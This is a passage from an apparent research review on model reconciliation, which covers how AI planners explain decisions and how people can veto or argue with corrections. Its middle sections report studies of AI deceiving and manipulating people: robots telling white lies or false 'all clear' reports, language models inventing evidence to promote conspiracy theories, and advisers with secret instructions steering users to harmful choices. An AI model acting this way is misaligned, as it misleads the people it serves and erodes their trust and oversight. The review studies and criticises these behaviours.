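They attribute the appeal of short explanations to the effort of giving and understanding longer ones. If Bob takes Alice literally, the second name is worth 0.5 to him, so she should leave it out only if the effort of saying it is greater than 0.5. The second name is worth less if he can guess it. Suppose he knows that Dana takes his milk nine days out of ten and Charlie only one day in ten, independently of each other. When he hears that Charlie took it, he will be 90% sure that Dana did too, and he will confront both.

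Once the plan is optimal in the listener's model, the program that generates an MCE counts any further correction only as a drawback, however useful that correction would be to the listener.

### Comparing remedies

An AI could give monotonic explanations, warn the listener that it has left things out, or shorten an explanation only if the listener can still predict the AI's behaviour. These remedies address different problems.

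| Problem | Monotonic explanation | Warning about omissions | Limit on prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later fact overturns the explanation | Prevents it | Prepares the listener | May not prevent it |
| Acceptance depends on a mistake | Prevents it | Reveals that this is possible | May not prevent it |
| Predictions fail on new tasks | No protection | Encourages caution | Keeps errors within the limit |
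| The listener misreads silence | No protection | Mostly prevents it | Helps only if the AI anticipates the inference |

Monotonic explanations have the advantage that researchers already know how to compute them, although in Rover this took far longer than finding an MCE. When several explanations are the same size, the AI could choose the one that best predicts its behaviour elsewhere. For the Fetch in its usual positions, it would choose A and C over B and C.

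The robot could give a warning without doing any search. It could say that moving requires a tucked arm, that there are other conditions too, and that the observer should ask about them before driving it. The observer still wouldn't know about crouching, but would have no reason to treat the robot's silence about it as evidence that it isn't required.

The two models will nearly always differ somewhere, so a general warning would come with almost every explanation, and people would soon learn to ignore it. The AI already has the list of differences, so it could easily make the warning more useful by naming the action concerned. *Explanation Navigator* proposes a conversation that guides people when they read more into an explanation than it supports. This would spare listeners who don't need the extra information, as long as the system could recognise those who do.

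Besch and colleagues want to reconcile everything the robot and the user know about the objects and actions involved, not just explain one plan. But their system finds differences through the user's questions, so it can miss a mistake the user never asks about.

To limit prediction errors directly, a designer would need a set of tasks that the listener is likely to meet. Let $P(t)$ be the probability of task $t$. Let $\text{err}(t, E)$ be 0 if the plan that the listener expects after explanation $E$ is one of the AI's best plans for that task, and 1 if it isn't. The AI would then look for the explanation that makes the current plan optimal and solves

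$$\min_E |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_t P(t)\,\text{err}(t, E) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of errors the designer will accept. The formula resembles the one that Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues used for their warehouse robot, except that it counts wrong predictions where theirs counted moves that people found puzzling.

If the Fetch is equally likely to start in each of the four positions, A alone meets a limit of 25%. Any stricter limit requires all three corrections. The program would never choose one of the monotonic pairs, so a designer who also wanted monotonicity would have to require it separately. The designer could also give more weight to dangerous errors, such as driving with the arm out.

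This approach would take a lot of computation. With ten differences and a hundred tasks, there could be 102,400 combinations to check, and each might need a run of the planner. The program couldn't save time by assuming that adding true corrections always improves predictions, because learning B after A makes some predictions worse.

Counting whole plans as right or wrong is also rather coarse. Vasileiou and Yeoh suggest a finer measure of belief change, which counts a person's conclusions instead of the statements they started from. It divides the number of conclusions the person gained or lost by the total number they held before or after the change. In their insomnia example, making an exception for Charlie scores 0.5, while dropping the general rule scores 0.67 because it also removes the conclusion about Diana. A designer could use the same measure to compare the listener's conclusions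 with the AI's.

Any such calculation is only as accurate as the AI's estimate of how people will respond to the explanation, so someone would have to test the explanation on people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a suitable test for systems that answer questions. A predictor sees a question, the system's answer and a new question about the same material, and guesses how the system will answer the new question. The predictor then guesses again after seeing an explanation of the original answer. For a robot, the new questions could be new starting positions. Testing only the usual position would miss all the errors that the table shows an observer making after hearing A.

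## When the same method is used to persuade

The Fetch robot left out information about tucking and crouching, but everything it told its observer was true. The only guarantee of this is the rule that every correction must agree with the AI's own model. The rest of the method would still work if a designer dropped that rule or changed the goal of the search.

### Three objectives

An AI that can predict how a correction will change a listener's beliefs could use that prediction to get the listener to accept a decision, to make their beliefs accurate, or to get them to act in a way that serves its own goal. Let $a(M)$ be what the listener does if they believe model $M$, and let $U(a)$ be how well action $a$ serves the AI's goal.

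| Objective | What the AI looks for | In the rescue scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | $C(\pi, M_L + E) = C^*(M_L + E)$ | The commander agrees that the robot's route is the best one |
| Accuracy | The fewest differences between $M_L + E$ and $M_A$ | The commander's map matches the robot's |
| Compliance | The highest $U(a(M_L + E))$ | The commander sends a second rescuer where the robot needs one |

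Standard model reconciliation is used to get the listener to accept the AI's plan, and it uses only true corrections. The listener's beliefs become more accurate only as a by-product. The listener judges the plan, and the method does not account for what they do next, including whether they comply.

One correction can serve all three objectives. If a corridor is full of rubble, telling the commander about it justifies the robot's detour, improves the map and keeps rescuers out. The objectives conflict when a false belief would be more useful to the AI than a true one, or when the AI leaves out facts that would have changed the listener's mind.

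### White lies

As early as 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues noted at the end of their paper that a planner without the truth rule could give explanations it knows to be false. They thought this might raise significant ethical concerns, but also "exciting research problems".

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) give an example from the rescue scenario. A searcher takes a winding route, and a teammate asks why. The teammate's map shows a simple path through a door on the left, but rubble now blocks that path. Reporting one heap of rubble isn't enough to explain the route, so the searcher would have to report all of them. The searcher could instead explain the route with a single false statement, that the door is blocked.

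Suppose three heaps are the only differences between the maps. The true explanation makes three corrections and leaves the teammate with an accurate map. The white lie makes only one change, so a search for the shortest explanation would return it. But the lie leaves the three old mistakes on the map and adds a fourth, making the map less accurate than if the searcher had said nothing.

The lie may do no harm if the teammate only wanted to know about the route. It could matter a lot if they later need the room behind the door, or walk into rubble that nobody mentioned. If they find the door open, the route will look strange again and they will have reason to doubt anything else the searcher told them.

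The same paper contains a better answer, although it presents it as a separate case. The searcher could truthfully say that the left and right blocks have no connection in the upper part of the map, which is as short as the lie. A planner would miss this answer if its model had statements about individual locations but none about whole blocks. The lie therefore seems necessary partly because of the model's vocabulary, and a designer could fix this by adding true summaries to the possible corrections. The searcher may not have thought in terms of blocks when planning the route, so the summary may not describe how they found it, but it is still a good reason to take that route.

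Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, describes a white lie as moving the listener's model towards a model other than the AI's own. The example is a personal assistant that lies to its user to make them eat healthily. This drops the rule that explanations must be true, and it also changes the objective. The searcher wanted a teammate to accept a route, whereas the assistant is trying to change what its user does.

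### Whether lying is harder to compute

Sreedharan and colleagues explain that an AI could use the usual search to find lies if it could make any change to the listener's model instead of only true ones. They add that the AI would then have many more possibilities to search, so telling the truth might be computationally easier.

They are right about the number of possibilities. Suppose the AI could add or delete any of 100 statements, and only 10 of them are real differences between the models. There are then 1,024 sets of true corrections and about $10^{30}$ sets of any kind. But a program that tries small sets first will stop at the first one that works, so it may test far fewer than the total. The table shows the most sets it could have to test.

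| Corrections in the shortest explanation | True corrections only | Any corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 101 |
| 3 | 176 | 166,751 |
| 5 | 638 | About 79 million |

Dropping the truth rule can never make the shortest explanation longer, because all the true explanations are still available. If the shortest explanation has three corrections with or without the rule, searching without it can take far longer. But if the shortest true explanation needs five corrections and a single false one would be enough, the program could need 638 tests to find the true explanation and at most 101 to find the lie. A lie may therefore be easier to find when it shortens the explanation most, which is also when lying is most tempting.

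A useful lie also has to be believable, which the basic search doesn't check. The AI might tell a teammate standing next to the door that the door is blocked. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest limiting the search to changes that could plausibly have happened, which would also make it smaller, or using a language model to generate related facts and actions that the AI could invent.

The argument doesn't apply to a language model that writes its explanations directly. Such a model doesn't search through sets of corrections, and it can write a false sentence about as quickly as a true one.

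### Asking people whether a lie is acceptable

Chakraborti and Kambhampati surveyed 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants imagined two teammates searching a building after an earthquake and rated on a five-point scale whether it was fine for one to mislead the other.

| People | Who misleads whom |
|---|---|
| 49 | The participant misleads a human teammate |
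| 50 | A robot misleads its human teammate |
| 48 | The participant misleads a robot teammate |

One scenario is the white lie about the door. Another is belief shaping, which means changing a teammate's beliefs so that they act in a way that helps the team. One searcher falsely reports that an area is "already explored and is all clear" so that the other will go elsewhere without discussion. In the third scenario, a searcher who has no key to a door blocks the teammate's other route so that the teammate has to open the door. The white lie is meant to gain acceptance, while the other two are meant to gain compliance.

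Most people were either for or against belief shaping, with few in between. Their opinions depended little on who was misleading whom, or on whether the teammate would later find out from a replay. People were more receptive to the white lie, and about 60% approved of telling it to a robot. Approval of the lie disappeared when they learned that the teammate would find out, unless the teammate was a robot. Approval for blocking the route was also highest when the victim was a robot, again at about 60%, and fell when the teammate would find out.

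The true summary about the two blocks was much less controversial. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to it, and more than half approved, even though the scenario made clear that the searcher hadn't reasoned in those terms.

The answers are weak evidence of how people would react to a robot that lied to them, because no participant was in the position of the person being lied to, as the paper describes the conditions. The questions also included a justification, that the lie "achieves greater teaming performance" or explains the plan more effectively, so participants didn't have to consider whether it would. In a real search, a false "all clear" could leave an area unsearched if the person who meant to search it is delayed. The third scenario was also confusingly worded, with a question about "untrue information" when the searcher had only blocked a path.

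With about 50 people in each group, a ten-percentage-point gap between two groups on one question could easily be due to chance. Participants earned a dollar, and nothing depended on their answers. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the survey a thought experiment and suggest that higher stakes, such as saving lives, might change the results.

In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that people seem open to such lies if the lies are guaranteed to help the team. But they ask how anyone could guarantee this, since the robot's sensors may be faulty or it may have overlooked something. They also think a teammate may forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie that went wrong.

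Chakraborti and Kambhampati also compare these lies to placebos, which doctors have sometimes given to patients who believed they were getting an active drug. A placebo works partly because the patient trusts the doctor, and that trust is likely to fade as people learn that doctors do this. The philosopher Sissela Bok called this "cumulative harm". The harm is probably greater with robots, because many of them may run the same program, and people who learned that one gives false explanations would have good reason to doubt the rest.

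### Persuading someone with an honest test

Keeping the truth rule doesn't prevent persuasion. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict only the guilty, knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone.

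The prosecutor can't lie but can choose which test to run. The judge knows exactly how reliable the test is, and the prosecutor has to report the result whatever it is. A perfect test would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a test that is always positive for guilty people and is also positive for a fraction $q$ of innocent ones. After a positive result, the probability of guilt is

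$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}$$

This is at least 1/2 if $q$ is at most 3/7. When $q$ is 3/7, the results for 100 typical defendants are as follows.

| | Positive: convicted | Negative: acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. Nobody has lied, and the judge has drawn the right conclusion from every result. But the test hasn't helped the judge at all. With it, the judge reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as by acquitting everyone. A perfect test would have given the right verdict for all 100.

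To design the test, the prosecutor needs a model of the listener. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least $t$, the best test gets a share $0.3/t$ of defendants convicted, which is 60% when the threshold is 50% and 33% when it is 90%. A prosecutor who assumes a threshold of 50% when it is really 60% gets no convictions, because a positive result raises the probability of guilt only to 50%. Assuming 60% when it is really 50% loses far fewer convictions, since the judge still convicts half of the defendants.

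An AI that explains its decisions may have more freedom than the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses the test before knowing the result and can't hide the result afterward. An AI can look at all the facts first and then decide which to mention, as the warehouse robot did when it picked whichever messages would stop people objecting. A listener who knew how the AI chose its facts could allow for this, but most listeners have no way to find out.

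### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Experiments with language models show how much a truthfulness rule helps. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

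The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o. In two of them, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence, while in the other it had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | People | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
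| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o with truth instruction | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The truth instruction cut the average effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds but made little difference to debunking. This is good evidence that a simple rule can favour true conclusions, at least when nobody is trying to get round it.

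The rule worked partly because the model sometimes refused to persuade. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the rule's effect to such cases. The share seems to be a little under half based on the published averages, because the average increase in belief in the remaining conversations works out at about 8 points. That is less than the 11.9 points without the rule, but still a substantial shift towards theories that were mostly false.

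The model did this mainly with true statements. It could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context, or pair two true claims to imply a false one. Psychologists call this paltering. Even in the studies where the model was free to invent evidence, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theories by about 11 points.

Model reconciliation has the same weakness because its truth rule applies to each correction separately. The Fetch robot's explanation, for example, did not mention crouching. The main difference is that the planning program leaves things out to be brief, while the language model was instructed to persuade.

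In the fourth study, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. When asked to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14 points because it usually argued against the theory instead. In these conversations, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini.

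Participants in this study also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking the theory reduced the share of people who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Promotion changed people's beliefs without making them much more willing to post in favour of the theory, so an AI that persuades people to accept a claim may still not get them to act on it.

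People who had heard the AI argue for a theory then learned that it had probably misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the study of GPT-4o without safeguards, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. However, the correction came within minutes and with an explicit warning. It also targeted false claims, and a model that misleads people with true statements may make few of those.

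### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested compliance more directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an adviser based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

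Some people had a neutral adviser that tried to help them. Others had one with a secret instruction to steer them towards a particular harmful option. A third adviser had the same instruction and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
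| Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for harmful purchases with the neutral adviser and the one with only a hidden aim. The effect sizes in the paper fit the figures in the table.)

The hidden aim accounted for nearly all of the effect. Adding the tactics didn't lead to more harmful choices, and it may have made the adviser's motive easier to notice. Among people who discussed purchases, 28.9% of those with the tactical adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only a hidden aim. Even so, more than three-quarters of participants found each of the manipulative advisers helpful.

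The stakes were unusually low, because the products had no brand names and nobody spent any money. People might check more carefully before a real purchase. They also had little to check, since they had only a short description of each product. The neutral adviser's results are a little worrying too, because more than a quarter of purchase decisions moved to a harmful option even though the adviser was meant to help. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may be responsible.

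### Explanations for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) examined whether a persuasive explanation can keep people's trust when the answer is wrong. In the study, 205 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

In about 65% of cases, people said they relied on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). People who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling the two apart, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

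That comparison makes people look more gullible than they were, because it includes only ratings that people said they based on the explanation. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably say they had used their own knowledge, so their low rating would be left out. Many participants trusted wrong answers less overall. Among people with a bachelor's or master's degree, trust was nearly 0.6 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

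The averages also conceal large differences between questions. On easy questions, people trusted right answers more than wrong ones (4.98 against 3.69), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56), but not in mathematics, history or law. Explanations therefore seem to mislead people most when they are least able to check the answer, which is also when they are most likely to want an explanation.

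The study measured how much people said they trusted an answer, which isn't the same as relying on it to make a decision.

### Reconciling statements with no truth to check

In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) asked 13 language models to explain away apparent contradictions. For example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, which makes sense if she buys it for her colleagues.

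The task closely resembles model reconciliation, with another language model as the listener. Let $p$ be the statement that the judge already accepts, $h$ the one that seems to contradict it, and $e$ the explanation. The explanation succeeds if

$$J(p + e,\ h) = \text{follows} \qquad \text{and} \qquad J(p,\ e) \ne \text{contradicts}$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict on how the second item relates to the first. In other words, the explanation must make the puzzling statement likely without contradicting what the judge already accepts. It doesn't have to be true. The statements came from a collection of sentence pairs, so there was usually no fact of the matter to check. Cassie might equally well be buying the coffee for her neighbour.

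The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on about 63% of 195 pairs, and the smallest on between 11% and 16%. Most models could avoid contradicting the accepted statement but were less often able to make the other one follow from it. The judge was fairly strict, rejecting almost all of a set of explanations the researchers designed to look relevant without resolving the contradiction.

Inventing a possible explanation is a reasonable test of imagination, and Chan and colleagues found that training a model to do it improved its accuracy on two tests of reasoning about stories. The score from this task would be a poor guide for an AI that explains its own decisions, because any explanation the listener finds coherent, such as "The door is blocked", would get full marks whether or not it is true.

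### Whether knowing the listener makes an AI more persuasive

Much of the worry about this method is that an AI that models what a listener believes could presumably find the false or selective claim that would work best on them. The evidence so far suggests that personal information adds less than one might expect, at least in politics. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants' views moved by about 10 points out of 100 on average. Models that gave more facts were more persuasive, but adapting the answers to people's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much".

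Results from Costello and colleagues suggest one possible reason. The researchers looked for characteristics that predicted how far a conversation would move someone. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, and those who used it often were harder to move. Age, race, religiosity and political views did not reliably predict how far someone moved. A model may therefore gain little by adapting its arguments to such details.

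But a demographic profile isn't a listener's model in the sense of model reconciliation, because knowing someone's age and party doesn't reveal whether they think a certain door is open. In the conspiracy studies, the AI started with the participant's description of the theory, so it could adapt to their beliefs in every condition. Sabour and colleagues gave the participant's personality scores to all three advisers, including the neutral one. So neither experiment can show how much this information added.

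A direct test would give one AI an accurate estimate of what the listener believes about a particular decision, give another AI an estimate of someone else's beliefs, and compare how often listeners accept a false claim from each. The prosecutor example suggests the difference could be large when a decision depends on a single threshold, but it may well be small when people are weighing dozens of facts about politics.

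Simon's main reason for not worrying is that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. This is less reassuring for AI explanations, because a commander who asks a robot why it took a certain route is already listening.

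## When the AI is the one that is wrong

Model reconciliation moves the listener's beliefs towards the AI's model, even where that model is wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor in the rescue scenario reports rubble in a corridor that is clear. The robot takes a longer route, the commander asks why, and the robot answers that the corridor is blocked. The answer is short, agrees with the robot's model and makes the route optimal on the commander's updated map, so it counts as a good explanation under the theory. But the commander, whose old map correctly showed the corridor as clear, now wrongly believes it is blocked.

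Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) accept that the robot's model "need not be the ground truth", but argue that a robot can explain only from what it believes. They leave correcting the robot to further dialogue, for example when an AI advises a person who makes the final decision.

The reply is fair but incomplete. An honest explanation has to mention any false belief the robot acted on, and this may be how the commander discovers the faulty sensor. But a commander who believes that the robot is reporting its model truthfully may still doubt that the corridor is blocked, and the basic method gives them no way to say so.

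Even a very accurate AI may be wrong in many of its corrections, because it corrects people only where they disagree. Let $a$ be the share of true-or-false facts that the AI has right and $l$ the share that the listener has right. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the AI is right when they disagree is

$$\frac{a(1-l)}{a(1-l) + (1-a)\,l}$$

If an AI is right about 95% of true-or-false facts, a listener is right about 90%, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in only 68% of their disagreements. Nearly a third of its corrections would make the listener's beliefs worse.

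### Letting the commander refuse

In *RADAR*, Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) describe a decision aid that lets its user reject a correction. RADAR helps a commander plan the response to a fire. The commander is responsible for the result and may have information that the planner lacks. Sreedharan and colleagues add in their book that such a system may collect information automatically, so that its model drifts from the one the user approved.

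The example, set in Tempe, Arizona, goes as follows:

1. The commander suggests some actions and RADAR completes the plan. It alerts the chief of one fire station before sending big engines from there, and the chief of another before sending rescuers.
2. The commander sees no need for the alerts and asks for an explanation. RADAR finds two preconditions that the commander's model lacks, one for sending engines and one for sending rescuers.
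3. The commander accepts the precondition for rescuers and rejects the one for engines.
4. RADAR updates its own model and makes a new plan.
5. The commander asks for an explanation of the new plan. RADAR has none to give, because the two models no longer differ in any way that affects it.

The last step would be the same whether RADAR or the commander was right about the engines. Grover and colleagues introduce both alerts as requirements that RADAR "knows" to hold. If they do hold, the commander was wrong and the veto removed a correct rule from the planner.

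The same could happen with the Fetch robot. Suppose its operator rejected the correction that moving requires a tucked arm, and the robot updated its model to match. It would still have the rule about crouching, but could satisfy it by lowering its torso without tucking its arm. The new plan would have four steps, like the old one, but the robot might tip over.

A veto also applies only to the statements in the explanation. If the Fetch mentions only its arm, the operator can't reject a mistaken rule about its torso, so short explanations leave more of the AI's model unexamined. A mistake that the AI and the listener share never comes up, because the method covers only differences between their models.

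Nobody has tested how well people use RADAR's veto. Fire chiefs are hard to recruit, so Grover and colleagues tested a related program, iPass, with students planning their university courses. Students saved time and were more satisfied when iPass checked their plans and suggested courses. But the four groups differed only in whether they had those two features. iPass also assumed that students knew none of the rules, which left them little to dispute.

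A later version, *RADAR-X* (2020), lets the commander propose part of a different plan by specifying some actions and their order. If the proposal is feasible, the system builds a plan around it. If not, the system explains why and looks for the closest plan that would work. The commander can therefore overrule the system's choice of plan, but not its judgment of what is possible. *RADAR-X* also assumes that both sides agree about the starting state, which excludes disputes such as whether a road is open.

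Sometimes the person's view is the standard from the start. D3WA+, a tool that Sreedharan and colleagues also describe, helps designers write the planning model behind a chatbot. When the model produces no conversation, or one the designer didn't expect, the tool shows them which part of the model is responsible so they can fix it. The explanation works much as it does elsewhere, but the program's model changes instead of the person's.

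### Repairing the robot's model

Besch and colleagues built an assistive robot arm whose explanations are the first step in correcting an error. When the robot says why it can't do something, the user can accept the answer or object to it. For example, if the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply, "But the drawer is actually closed!"

What happens next depends on the mistake. If the robot has the state of something wrong, such as the drawer, a language model finds the matching entry in the robot's records and overwrites it. If the robot has failed to detect an object, the repair takes longer:

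1. A model that can interpret images looks for the object in the robot's camera picture.
2. If it finds the object, it suggests how to move the wheelchair so that the robot's own detection system gets a better view.
3. If it doesn't find the object, or if moving doesn't help, the system adds the object to the robot's records anyway. The user steers the gripper to the object to show where it is.

Users can't fill gaps in the robot's general knowledge this way. Teaching it to recognise a new kind of object or perform a new action often takes an expert.

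In a pilot on the real robot, the researchers themselves played the user. The robot at first couldn't grasp a greenish cup or a thermos bottle, but after the repairs it offered both actions and completed them. The researchers left out suggestions about moving the wheelchair to keep the pilot simple, and tested those separately on 16 simulated cases. They suspect that weak spatial reasoning caused some of the errors in that test. The simulation did not score the other kind of repair, overwriting a state. That omission matters because the robot accepts what the user says as true, so a user who is wrong about the drawer will make the robot wrong too.

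Besch and colleagues assume that the user has noticed a problem. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose that the robot should also ask for clarification when the person does something unexpected. A language model then infers whether the robot or the person is missing a fact, and what that fact is. The robot either adds the fact to its own model or tells the person, who repeats it back.

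In this proposal each side tries to predict the other. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_L$ be what the AI and the person plan to do, and $\hat\pi_A$ and $\hat\pi_L$ what the other side expects of them. The exchange of facts should minimise

$$d(\hat\pi_A, \pi_A) + d(\hat\pi_L, \pi_L)$$

where $d$ measures how far an expectation is from the actual plan. The process ends when both distances are small. Two partners who share a mistake could meet this condition, since it tests whether they can predict each other and not whether their facts are true.

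Moorman and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both sides' beliefs are incomplete but correct. They planned an experiment, not yet run when they described it, in which a person and a robot host a dinner party. The truth is everything that either of them knew at the start, so their beliefs don't conflict and neither has to give one up.

### Arguing with the AI

People who disagree usually give reasons. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) turns the explanation into a debate with fixed rules. The listener opens by asking about a decision, and the two sides then take turns. An argument is a consistent set of statements that entails a conclusion and would not entail it if any statement were removed.

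| Move | Who can make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Listener | The AI has used a premise that doesn't follow from the listener's own statements, and the listener hasn't asked about it before |
| Support | AI | The listener has just made a query, and the AI has an unused argument to answer it |
| Refute | Either | They have a new argument against something the other side has said |
| Understand | Either | They have no other move |

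The dialogue ends when the listener says "understand", which means they have no more questions or objections. It always ends, because each side has a limited number of statements and can't repeat an argument.

The researchers illustrate this with an abstract example. With a rescue robot in place of their letters, it might go like this:

1. The listener asks why the robot should take the east corridor.
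2. The AI answers that the main corridor has collapsed and that the east corridor also leads to the goal.
3. The listener objects that the east corridor is flooded.
4. The AI replies that its floor is dry.
5. The listener asks how the AI knows.
6. The AI answers that the pump is running, which keeps the floor dry.
7. The listener objects that the pump's cable runs through the main corridor. If that corridor has collapsed, as the AI says, the pump can't be running.
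8. The AI has no reply and says "understand".
9. The listener has nothing to add and says the same.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every completed dialogue is a success, meaning that the listener's statements can then be made to entail the AI's decision. They get this result by adding the AI's arguments to the listener's statements and deleting whatever conflicts with those arguments, without ever changing the AI's own statements. In the example, the listener seems to have won, since the AI couldn't answer the last objection, but they delete the rule about the pump on which that objection was based, along with the belief that the corridor is flooded.

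Their measure of understanding has the same bias. It averages the overlap between the two sides' statements and the overlap between their conclusions. The listener's score rises from 0 to 0.90. A single explanation would have raised it to 0.50 and left the rule about the pump unchanged.

Vasileiou and colleagues have a defence. They take the listener's statements to describe what the AI believes, and they chose the word "understand" because the listener doesn't have to agree. But the listener could finish the dialogue with an accurate picture of the AI's reasons and a good argument against them, and the AI would still send the robot down the east corridor.

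The simulations used 200 to 800,000 statements. In 62 of 64 settings, the dialogue brought the two sides closer together than a single explanation did. The longest dialogues averaged 556 moves, far more than a person would sit through.

The researchers also tested the method on 97 people, who had to find out why a household robot called Roomie was offline. One group got a single explanation, and the other could challenge Roomie by choosing from prepared questions.

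| | Single explanation (49 people) | Dialogue (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, out of 4 | 0.30 | 2.60 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.94 | 3.57 |

Both differences were statistically significant. In the dialogue group, the 37 people who asked more than one question averaged 3.02 on comprehension, compared with 1.18 for the 11 who asked only one.

The comprehension test had four questions with four options each, so guessing would have scored 1 on average. The first group did much worse than that, probably because the introduction had suggested wrong answers and their one explanation didn't correct them. For instance, the introduction said that a flashing light seemed to mean the internet port was in use, when the battery was low. The study shows that people learn more when they can ask for more explanation, but it doesn't show that argument itself helps. It also couldn't test whether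 people would catch Roomie's mistakes, because Roomie was right about everything.

In a later proposal, people can correct the AI too. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes out the arguments for a decision and a separate program determines which to accept. Each argument links to the text it came from. If the system recommends a drug and a doctor adds that the patient has a condition that makes it unsafe, the program recalculates and may recommend something else. The doctor's objection would therefore be considered in the decision, unlike the objection about the pump. The paper lists several open problems, including how to settle disagreements, how easily people can find mistakes, and whether checking the arguments would take longer than doing the work alone.

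### What the listener can check

Being able to reject corrections is better than accepting them all only if the commander has some way to tell good corrections from bad ones. With the AI that is right in 68% of disagreements, a commander who accepted every correction would be wrong 32% of the time, while one who rejected every correction would be wrong 68% of the time.

| Disputed statement | How the listener could check it |
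|---|---|
| The corridor is blocked | Look at it, or at the robot's camera picture |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Read the manual |
| Clearing the rubble uses a fifth of the battery | Compare records of earlier trips, if there are any |
| A minute's delay counts as much as 1% of the battery | No fact would settle it |

Besch and colleagues' setting is favourable because the user is in the same room as the drawer. The rescue commander is outside the building and may have to rely on the robot's sensors alone. In that case, a camera picture would be much better than a statement alone, since a fault in the rubble-detection program might not affect the picture. Even checkable facts may take too long to check during a fire.

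The last row differs from the others because an internal cost is somebody's choice about what matters. The AI can truthfully report that it uses this figure, and the commander may still think the figure is wrong for this rescue. Whoever is responsible for the outcome should be able to change the figure, preferably after seeing how that would change the plan.

### When neither side can check

If a disputed fact matters and nobody can check it in time, the best answer may be a plan that works either way. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that an AI adviser look for plans that are possible both in the person's model and in the one the AI takes to be true. Alerting the station chief before sending the engines is such a plan, because the engines can leave whether or not the alert was necessary. Such a plan won't always exist, because if each side thinks the other's corridor is blocked,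 no route works in both models.

Someone then has to yield, and who it should be depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on who is more likely to be right. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI is right, $h_A$ the harm from following the AI if it is wrong, and $h_L$ the harm from following the listener if the listener is wrong. Following the AI does less harm on average when

$$p > \frac{h_A}{h_A + h_L}$$

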